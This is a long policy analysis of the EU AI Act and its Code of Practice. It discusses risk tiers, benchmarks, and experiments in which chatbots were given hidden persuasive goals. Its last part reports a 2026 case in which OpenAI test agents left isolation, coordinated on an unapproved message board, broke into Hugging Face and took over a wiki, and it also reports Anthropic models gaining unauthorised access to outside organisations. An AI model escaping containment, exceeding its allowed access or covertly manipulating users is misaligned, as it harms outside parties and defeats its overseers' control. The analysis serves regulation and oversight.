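| Measure 3.5: monitoring | Patterns of use, complaints and reports | Monitoring is mandatory, but companies can choose the methods |
| Measure 4.1: decision | All the evidence gathered | Companies must take it into account |

Even the strictest of these rules on use, in Appendix 3.2, is mainly for measuring capability. Testers give the model realistic tools so that they don't underestimate what it can do. They learn little from this about what happens when millions of people have the same tools.

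The last row is the AI Office's best answer to a company that considers only capability. A company must justify how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, and risk includes the probability of harm. If a model's user base grew a hundredfold and the company learned of many more attacks, it could hardly dismiss this evidence on the grounds that the model's capabilities hadn't changed. But growth in use doesn't automatically move a model into a higher tier, so the AI Office would have to challenge the company's reasoning.

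Tiers based on capability are useful for cyber offence because a company can measure a model's skill before release, and because one competent attacker can do enormous damage. Harmful manipulation is harder to fit into these tiers because it may work through small effects on very many people.

The flexible rule for other risks might suit societal harms better. For example, a limit on how much the scores a model gives job applicants may differ between groups relates more directly to the harm than any measure of the model's capabilities.

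### Comparing one model with another

Appendix 2 reduces the work for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The earlier model, called the safe reference model, must have gone through the Code's full process or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company must also know that model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

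A new model qualifies with regard to a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- the company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen;
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", which are quick standard tests;
- the company knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reasonable grounds, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

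The company can then skip external evaluations of that risk and doesn't have to give outside testers free access after release. This makes sense when a company releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already tested thoroughly, because good evaluators are scarce and can spend their time on models with new abilities.

Benchmarks are poor for comparing models that have reached the top score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so no later model can score higher, even if it is more dangerous. In the Zero Energy results, both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, but the newer one took about a third of the time and cost less than half as much. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should rule out tests that models have already mastered, and companies must also consider known differences in capability. A company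 that looked only at success rates would still miss the improvements in speed and cost.

Repeated comparisons could also let risk rise gradually. Appendix 2 lets companies disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase risk. It is unclear whether a model that qualified under this rule can then serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, several small increases might add up to a large one even though each model passes its comparison.

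Growth in use is a problem even if capability stays the same. Suppose a reference model has 5 million users and an equally capable successor has 50 million. If the same share of users attempt attacks and succeed equally often, the successor is involved in ten times as many attacks. The company would have a good reason not to apply the rule, because Appendix 1.3 lists the number of users as a possible source of systemic risk. But Appendix 2 sets no limit on users and does not expressly require the company to compare the two models' user numbers.

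The Code also does not require anyone to add up the same risk across several models. Ten models could each pass the comparison while their combined use causes far more harm than the reference model did. Measure 4.1 refers to the "overall systemic risk", but this means all the risks from one model. The omission may not matter much for deliberate attacks, since an attacker who already has a good model gains little from another like it. It matters more for false information or biased decisions, where each additional use can affect someone new.

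### What standard benchmarks covered

In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues examined whether widely used benchmarks test the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as risk sources. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and chose five of the benchmarks these companies used. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions, for a total of 194,955 questions. A language model then sorted the questions by the capabilities and tendencies in the Code's list. To check the model's classifications, human experts classified a sample of 597 questions.

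On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably, leaving 7.2% for everything else. The researchers found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously, although these abilities are central to the risk of losing control of a model.

The small remainder is odd, because about 30% of the questions came from BBQ, a benchmark that measures social bias. The language model apparently classified many of these questions as tests of something else. The figures for individual categories are therefore less convincing than the finding that no questions covered loss of control.

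The choice of benchmarks also limits what the study can show about cyber offence. Prandi and colleagues left out programming tests and included no specialised hacking tests. Their results show that general-knowledge benchmarks alone are not enough for a risk assessment. They don't show that companies failed to test for dangerous skills in other ways.

Cyber testing has since gone well beyond such question sets. Zero Energy requires a model to plan over many hours, use tools and work without supervision, all of which are capabilities on the Code's list. Irregular's tasks cover several stages of an attack. These tests fill part of the gap that Prandi and colleagues found, but they don't show whether a model would try to evade oversight on its own initiative, and they measure one model at a time.

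### The AI Office and outside evaluators

However good the tests are, someone has to decide when a company has tested enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that providers still largely define what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop. She proposes a public classification of these choices that would require companies to disclose them but not dictate what they choose. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. She argues that this access isn't enough if the underlying judgements remain hidden.

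GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* identifies similar problems for biological risks, to which the same procedure applies. Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so their results are hard to compare. They pay less attention to special arrangements such as "trusted access" programmes, which can change a model's risks. Outsiders see little of how companies respond to warning signs after release. The difficulty of comparing results weakens an important argument for a short list of mandatory risks, that the AI Office could compare how well companies assess them.

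The AI Office has started with the quality of the evaluators. At a workshop in July 2026, it showed experts from 19 organisations a proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, reports that participants welcomed the proposal but raised questions about how to score financial and managerial independence. These questions matter because a company may choose and pay its own evaluators.

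The next workshop, planned for January 2027, concerns a more ambitious approach called "embedded evaluation". The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines this as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office wants advice on which systemic risks the method suits, how long the access should last, what the evaluators may publish and when a provider may black out parts of their reports.

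Embedded evaluators could help identify more than dangerous capabilities. The access under discussion includes monitoring systems, incident records and logs of the company's internal model use, which could reveal problems that pre-release tests missed. But an evaluator inside OpenAI would see only OpenAI's records. Detecting failures shared by several companies' models would require comparing findings, and the AI Office is best placed to do that because it receives every signatory's Model Reports.

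## Harmful manipulation: the societal risk on the mandatory list

Harmful manipulation is hard to fit into capability tiers because its harm may come from small effects on very many people. Experiments since 2025 have measured the effect on each person, but much less is known about how many people such persuasion reaches.

### What the Code counts as manipulation

Appendix 1.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes harmful manipulation as the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting for the "strategic distortion" of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. It particularly mentions long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. A party that runs thousands of chatbots to mislead voters about a rival would fit this description, as would a lobbyist whose AI agent gives a minister a distorted picture of a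 bill over several weeks.

The word "strategic" implies that somebody is pursuing an aim. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). This would count as strategic if someone had changed the chatbot's instructions to influence its users, but not if a malfunction had produced the same output.

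A gradual loss of shared facts doesn't fit it either. Suppose millions of people stop reading newspapers and ask chatbots instead, and each chatbot makes different small mistakes. After a few years, voters might no longer agree on what a pension reform had changed, although nobody planned this. This kind of risk falls under the Code's open route, where a signatory could drop it as easily as it could drop discrimination.

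It is also unclear when persuasion becomes distortion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers evidence a person can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses the person's ability to reason. The Code lists persuasion as a means of manipulation without making this distinction. Most experiments don't make it either, since they record how far people's opinions move, regardless of the cause.

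### What the experiments measured

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. The researchers instructed 19 language models to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with videos made by people.

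Velez and colleagues studied conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever there was an opening in the conversation. Another group used a normal version and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

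| Experiment | People | Comparison group | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | 5,198 | Unrelated video | 0.36 points on a five-point scale | 0.21 points after five weeks |
| Velez and colleagues, one open conversation | 1,406 | Conversation about autumn | 0.49 points on a five-point scale | None reported |
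| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 2,566 | Chatbot without the instruction | 0.05 points on a five-point scale | None reported |

The first three rows show that one conversation can change a person's stated opinion and that a good part of the change can last for weeks, but not that chatbots are uniquely persuasive. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a three-minute video of a teacher worked about as well as the chatbot, both immediately and after five weeks. In their second, with 5,267 people, the chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements. These comparisons matter if a risk counts as systemic only when advanced models add to it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, but a short text is easier to outperform than a professional video.

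Changing people's opinions also differs from changing their behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points, but the approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. A company that tests only attitudes could therefore underestimate a model's ability to get people to act.

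Akbulut and colleagues measured the attitudes and behaviour of 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and in some conversations also told it to use manipulative techniques. On public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one such technique when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet the added instruction usually didn't make it more successful. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, although this doesn't prove that they reduced it.

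A provider therefore can't measure influence by counting manipulative sentences. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and results in India mostly differed from those in the UK and the US, so a provider can't assume that a result for one topic in one country holds for other topics or countries. A provider that must assess risks across the EU would need evidence from several member states.

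Replacing the participants with another language model would be much cheaper. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o4-mini played a voter, and nearly all the models tested changed its position more than half the time. Such a test may be useful for a quick comparison, but a simulated voter can be easier to sway than a real one. Akbulut and colleagues also found that Gemini used more manipulative techniques with simulated participants than with people.

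### Why eight weeks had less effect than one conversation

In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation moved opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion. When they converted the results into a hypothetical yes-or-no vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points and hidden persuasion moved it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

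One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added a news story and suggested questions to steer users towards economic topics.

But low exposure explains only part of the difference. People who did receive the hidden argument moved by an estimated 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. A passing mention in a chat about household bills evidently persuades people much less than a discussion of the policy itself. The hidden argument took up a median of 54 words in a conversation, and the open one 212.

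The experiment may understate what a determined company could do. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and told it to be discreet, whereas a company could also train a model to persuade. However, users rated even this restrained version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

### From one conversation to an electorate

Estimating societal harm from a laboratory result requires strong assumptions, as an invented example shows. A chatbot has 20 million adult users in one country, and in an experiment, one conversation with it raises support for a party by two percentage points. Applying that effect to all users gives 400,000 extra supporters, but this assumes that every user has such a conversation, that the effect lasts until election day and that no opposing arguments weaken it.

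| Quantity | Invented value | Where the evidence would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 million | The company's records |
| Share who have at least one persuasive conversation | 5% | Data on real use |
| Shift from one conversation | 2 percentage points | Laboratory experiment |
| Extra effect of repeated conversations | × 1.5 | Long experiment and data on real use |
| Share of the shift left on election day | 40% | Follow-up surveys |
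| Share left after competing messages | 50% | Research during a real campaign |

The estimate then becomes:

20,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 1.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6,000 extra supporters

A new model twice as persuasive would raise this to 12,000. If the company instead redesigned its home page so that half of all users had a political conversation, the figure would rise to 60,000 with the same model. A test of persuasive ability would detect the first change but not the second.

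The company can take the two-point shift from a laboratory study and the persistence of the effect from a follow-up survey. It has to learn the rest from actual use, and some of that is hard even for the company to determine. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, in which about 0.51% were about elections and voting and about 0.01% were requests for voting advice. These are shares of conversations, so they don't show how many people discussed an election or how often Claude influenced them.

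Competing messages are harder still to account for, because they come from newspapers, relatives, parties and other companies' chatbots. If two parties used the same model to mislead voters, each could manipulate thousands of people, but their effects might cancel out in the final vote, and an estimate of net votes would then miss the harm.

The company cannot use just any laboratory figure in the formula either. An experimenter who pays people to discuss a policy measures the effect of that discussion, and a brief mention may have a much smaller effect. The quantities in the formula also affect each other. A chatbot that brought up politics in every conversation would reach more people, but many of them would probably stop trusting or using it.

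Chen and colleagues accounted for exposure by comparing the cost of persuading one voter, which they estimated at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. But they found that campaigns could expand their ordinary methods much more easily, because it is difficult to get large numbers of voters to talk to a political chatbot.

### How companies and the AI Office approach the tiers

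Google and OpenAI treat manipulation differently in their public frameworks. Google added a critical level for manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if severe additional harm would be likely to result. Because the definition includes likely harm as well as the ability to manipulate, a persuasion score alone can't show whether a model has reached the level. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues build on those Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro under this framework.

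OpenAI used to rate its models for persuasion, and it rated o1 "medium". Chen and colleagues criticise this rating because it relied mainly on how persuasive people thought the model's messages were, which is a poor guide to whether messages change anyone's mind. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It planned to address persuasion through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. But because OpenAI has signed the Code, it must also define a measurable tier for manipulation in the framework it gives the AI Office.

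The AI Office and the signatories discuss how to apply the Code in the Signatory Taskforce. At its meeting on 27 March 2026, they discussed scenarios and methods for harmful manipulation, as well as aggregate forecasts of risk tiers. Under Measure 1.1, each signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and it may base the estimate on forecasts made jointly with other providers.

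Such forecasts are likely to be less reliable for manipulation than for abilities that grow steadily with a model's size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times more training compute makes a model 1.6 points more persuasive, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A routine update could therefore move a model into a higher tier long before the company releases its next large model.

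### Can a capability tier describe this risk?

The case for a tier is that persuasion experiments now work well. They randomly assign real participants to groups and can detect differences between two versions of the same model. A company can therefore find out that its latest version is much more persuasive than the last one without having to predict an election, and it could respond with closer monitoring of political use before release. Persuasive ability also matters in a deliberate campaign, because someone planning one would want the most persuasive model available. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues, which lasted about three months, shows that researchers can measure exposure too.

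But smaller models can also be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained with about a thirteenth of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk, as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At each turn, they generated at least twelve possible replies and used a version of GPT-4o to choose the most promising one. The method therefore still relied on a large model, but a campaign with modest resources may not need a model that the Code covers.

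The ability to persuade is often beneficial. According to a review cited by Velez and colleagues, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. A tier based only on how far a model can move opinions would count this as a sign of danger. Accuracy would help to distinguish beneficial persuasion from harmful persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Models were generally more persuasive when told to argue this way.

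On balance, a capability tier is a reasonable warning sign for deliberate campaigns but a poor measure of the harm they do to society. The Code allows for a better measure because signatories may add others to their capability tiers. For example, a company could set a lower limit on persuasive effect for a chatbot with 100 million users than for one with 100,000. It could also set separate limits for inaccurate claims.

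Any tier that took use into account would need current data. At the Taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to analyse how people use a model after its release, to complement earlier tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Outsiders could also help detect covert steering by the company itself. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for answers that become more political. The auditors wouldn't need the company's user data, and they might notice a change like Grok's before anyone could measure its effect on voters.

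## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the first enforcement steps

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. An agent is a model running in software that lets it act on its own over many steps. The break-in gave the AI Office a case with far fewer unknowns than a chatbot's influence on voters, which a company can only estimate. METR investigated and found in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. In October, OpenAI said it had warned more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems.

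Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. In all these cases the models were being tested, whereas the AI Act mainly regulates what companies put on the market.

### Were the models on the market?

The Act's exemption for research and testing, in Article 2(8), ends once a company places a model on the market, so whether it covers OpenAI's test depends on which model was being tested. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models were involved and that one was Sol, the company's flagship. A flagship is normally already available to customers. If Sol was on the EU market in July, OpenAI was testing it after its release, and the exemption doesn't apply.

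The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as part of one model's life cycle, whether the work happens before or after release. It would therefore be hard for OpenAI to defend itself by saying that it was testing a different version from the one it sells, for example one with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal test model. The exemption fits the test model best. Mythos 5 is harder to classify because Anthropic had released it only to selected partners. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, so supplying one partner in the EU on a commercial basis could be enough to put the model on the EU market. If all the partners were outside the EU, Anthropic could argue that the model had not reached that market.

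### Does Article 55 cover testing?

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these events. Some think the exemption puts testing outside the Act, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Commission officials, according to Faisal, think the exemption stops protecting a company once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU.

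The officials' view is sensible as policy but has weak support in the text, which makes the exemption depend on what the company was doing and when. Article 2(8) does exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. But lawmakers wrote that phrase for planned trials, such as testing a CV sorter on real applicants, and an agent that accidentally reaches another company's servers is not obviously part of one.

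A better argument comes from Article 55 itself, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's *development*. Recital 114 calls for providers to evaluate models, particularly before first releasing them, and recital 115 refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, from July 2026, likewise says that companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. These provisions would cover very little if the exemption removed from the Act all work done before a model reaches the market.

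A company's lawyer could answer that the duty takes effect on release. On this reading, the provider must have tested the model and dealt with the risks by then, and the AI Office can ask for the results, but the Act doesn't regulate how the laboratory ran the test. A model that was never released would fall outside Article 55, even if the company ran thousands of copies internally every day. Recital 97 supports the opposite reading because it keeps systemic-risk models out of the exception for internal use, but a recital can't override an exemption in the operative text.

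The Commission's reading is stronger when a model is already on the market, but either reading is defensible when the model has never been released. This uncertainty matters because companies test their most capable models before releasing them.

Even if Article 55 applies, an escape doesn't prove that the company broke it. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would have to show that OpenAI overlooked or underestimated a danger it should have foreseen. It might also rely on the duty to protect the model, since signatories of the Code are expected to guard against insider threats, including from the models themselves, for instance by running them in isolated environments.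 METR's finding that supposedly isolated agents were in contact would be useful evidence on both points.

### Was it a serious incident?

A provider must report an event to the AI Office only if it is a "serious incident" under Article 3(49) (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). An agent counts as an AI system because it combines a model with tools and other software, so the break-in was a serious incident if it led to one of the harms in the definition.

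| Harm | Does the Hugging Face break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | No |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Very unlikely |
| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Possibly, if the agents obtained personal data |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Possibly, if private code counts as property |

The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, which applies here only by analogy, lists factors for assessing property damage, including the significance of the property and the permanence of the damage (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Hugging Face still has its code after someone copies it, so the permanent damage would mainly be the loss of secrecy.

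Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable but future incidents may not be. The definition makes reporting depend partly on luck. Suppose an agent escapes from a test, looks around another company's network and leaves without taking anything. The developer has lost control of it as completely as OpenAI lost control of its agents, but none of the four harms has occurred.

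### Deadlines and recipients

The Code of Practice partly closes this gap. Commitment 9 of its safety chapter sets deadlines for a first report, including one for serious cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) doesn't mention.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of a model's weights | 5 days |
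| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to start it. If OpenAI had learned on 10 July that its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems, its first report would have been due by 15 July. The report must cover the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

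These deadlines come from a voluntary code. Article 55 itself only requires the provider to report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a template for such reports, and filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Article 55 doesn't require the provider to tell the public or the European Parliament.

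Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post". He also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). But OpenAI also notified the AI Office. Both accounts can be true if the blog post came before the notification, or if by "the EU" Benifei meant its elected politicians. If he meant the politicians, his complaint is about the Act's design, because reports under Article 55 go to regulators and may never become public.

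### The incidents OpenAI did not report

Two other incidents suggest that OpenAI interpreted the duty narrowly. In September, independent security researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the alleged attempts. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had filed no formal incident report. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

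In the other incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a discussion forum. Euractiv writes that OpenAI did not report this one either. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a training company's blog post, claims that OpenAI did and that the Commission confirmed this. Euractiv's account is more credible because it appeared ten days later and its reporter had asked the Commission about OpenAI's reporting.

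Hennis argues that the wiki incident doesn't obviously meet the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), since nobody died, infrastructure kept running and messages on a dormant wiki are far from serious damage to property. He also points out that the Code covers "near misses", a wider category that isn't in the Act. Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must reassess its whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that its systemic risks are no longer acceptable. Such events can also oblige it to update a Model Report. OpenAI may therefore have had to act on the wiki incident even if it had no duty to report it.

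A company has to notice a near miss before it can act on it. Monitoring public forums, which the Code suggests but doesn't require, might have revealed the agents on the wiki. The reporting deadlines also start only when the company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can report incidents later. The Code reduces this advantage by requiring signatories to consider ways of finding incidents, including media reports and user complaints.

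### What the Commission can do since 2 August 2026

The break-in happened only weeks before the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must state its legal basis and purpose |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it, including to source code | The information received is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risks |
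| 93 | Request safety measures, or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Mitigation measures require an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern" |
| 101 | Fine the provider | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also fine a company for refusing a request for information, even if the company has broken no other rule. Article 93 uses the word "request", but the Commission can also fine a provider that ignores a request made under it.

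An implementing regulation that entered into force on 10 August sets out the enforcement procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how companies must give access to their models, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how proceedings open and close. Companies can see the Commission's file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings before it fines them.

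The Commission could have difficulty fining OpenAI for its conduct in July, when the company's duties under Article 55 already applied but the power to fine did not. OpenAI could invoke the general principle that an authority may not impose a penalty that was unavailable when the conduct took place. Failures that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that still ignored the danger of agents escaping, would be easier to punish.

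The Commission also has few people for this work. Stan reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July. In June, 40 of the Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, which is about 3,900 for each person in the evaluation unit. The unit would use software to review that many, and it can hire outside experts, but it still depends heavily on what companies choose to show it. The Commission plans to expand its evaluation capacity, especially for cybersecurity, by 2027.

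People outside the AI Office can supply some of the missing information. The Office has opened a complaint tool for the public, a channel for downstream providers and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel is probably the most valuable in a case like this, because a company's own staff may know about an escape that left no visible damage.

### The first information requests

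The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were not that simple. He had found the Office very cooperative until then. Companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

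Virkkunen described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect the models against theft by people or by AI, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of models after release. She didn't name the recipients. She said some providers received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

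These subjects closely match parts of the Code. They concern a company's security and procedures, and Virkkunen didn't mention discrimination or other harms on the open route when describing them. A first round of questions soon after a series of break-ins would naturally focus on security, so this doesn't show that the Office will ignore those harms later.

If a company doesn't answer such a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine only if it fails to answer the second. The Commission can also test the model or require specific measures.

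### Waiting for Mythos

Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after the company released the model to selected partners. Anthropic had offered the agency access to its Mythos model by June. Virkkunen said at the time that such access would become mandatory, where necessary, once the AI Office had its full powers.

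Article 92 gives the AI Office, not ENISA, access to models for its own evaluations, so the delay doesn't show that the article failed. ENISA also needs such a model for a different purpose, to understand which attacks European organisations should prepare for. But Mythos 5 was one of the models in Anthropic's three incidents. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, more than six weeks before Euronews reported that the EU's cybersecurity experts could examine the model.

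For much of this wait, the EU had to rely on Anthropic's goodwill. Since August, the AI Office has been able to demand access to a systemic-risk model that falls under the Act. A company that gives a model only to partners outside the EU might still argue that the Act doesn't cover it, so the argument about the testing exemption affects access as well as fines.

### From questions to possible proceedings

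The Commission's first public response to the incidents was mild. On 31 July, senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks.

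On the same day, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, whether people can still monitor advanced models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. In her opening remarks, Virkkunen said the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. The meeting could matter later because, if the panel issues a qualified alert about a systemic risk, the AI Office has a specific ground for evaluating the model under Article 92.

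Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient before it sent its requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' reporting. In November it asked for more. The questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

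The question about effects in the EU matters legally because Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level", and the definition of systemic risk requires a significant impact on the Union market. An attack on a platform with many European users can probably meet these conditions. An intrusion into one small company outside the EU would be less likely to meet them, although it might reveal the same weakness in the developer's controls.

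As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing cases against both companies and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies to its requests.

Some critics want it to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and several politicians and researchers urge EU leaders to support every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare about their models. The second demand seems more urgent, because a fine based on a company's incomplete account of an incident could easily fail in court.

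### A favourable case for rules on single models

The break-in is about as easy a case for the Act as a real incident can be. OpenAI provided the models, ran the test and kept the records, and Hugging Face knew that something had happened. The harm also falls under loss of control and cyber offence, two of the Code's four mandatory risks, so OpenAI can't treat it as optional. With a biased recruitment tool, by contrast, the evidence would be spread across Mistral AI, the software company and thousands of employers.

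Defenders of the regime can point out that the Commission moved from its first requests to preparing possible proceedings in little more than three months, which is fast for an EU investigation of large companies. They can also argue that the Code clarified what the Act left vague, because it lists serious cyberattacks as reportable and gives companies five days to report them. But the case has shown that it is still unclear whether the Act covers a model before its release and which escapes a company must report. A duty to report every unauthorised exit from a test environment, regardless of the damage, would settle much of the uncertainty about reporting.

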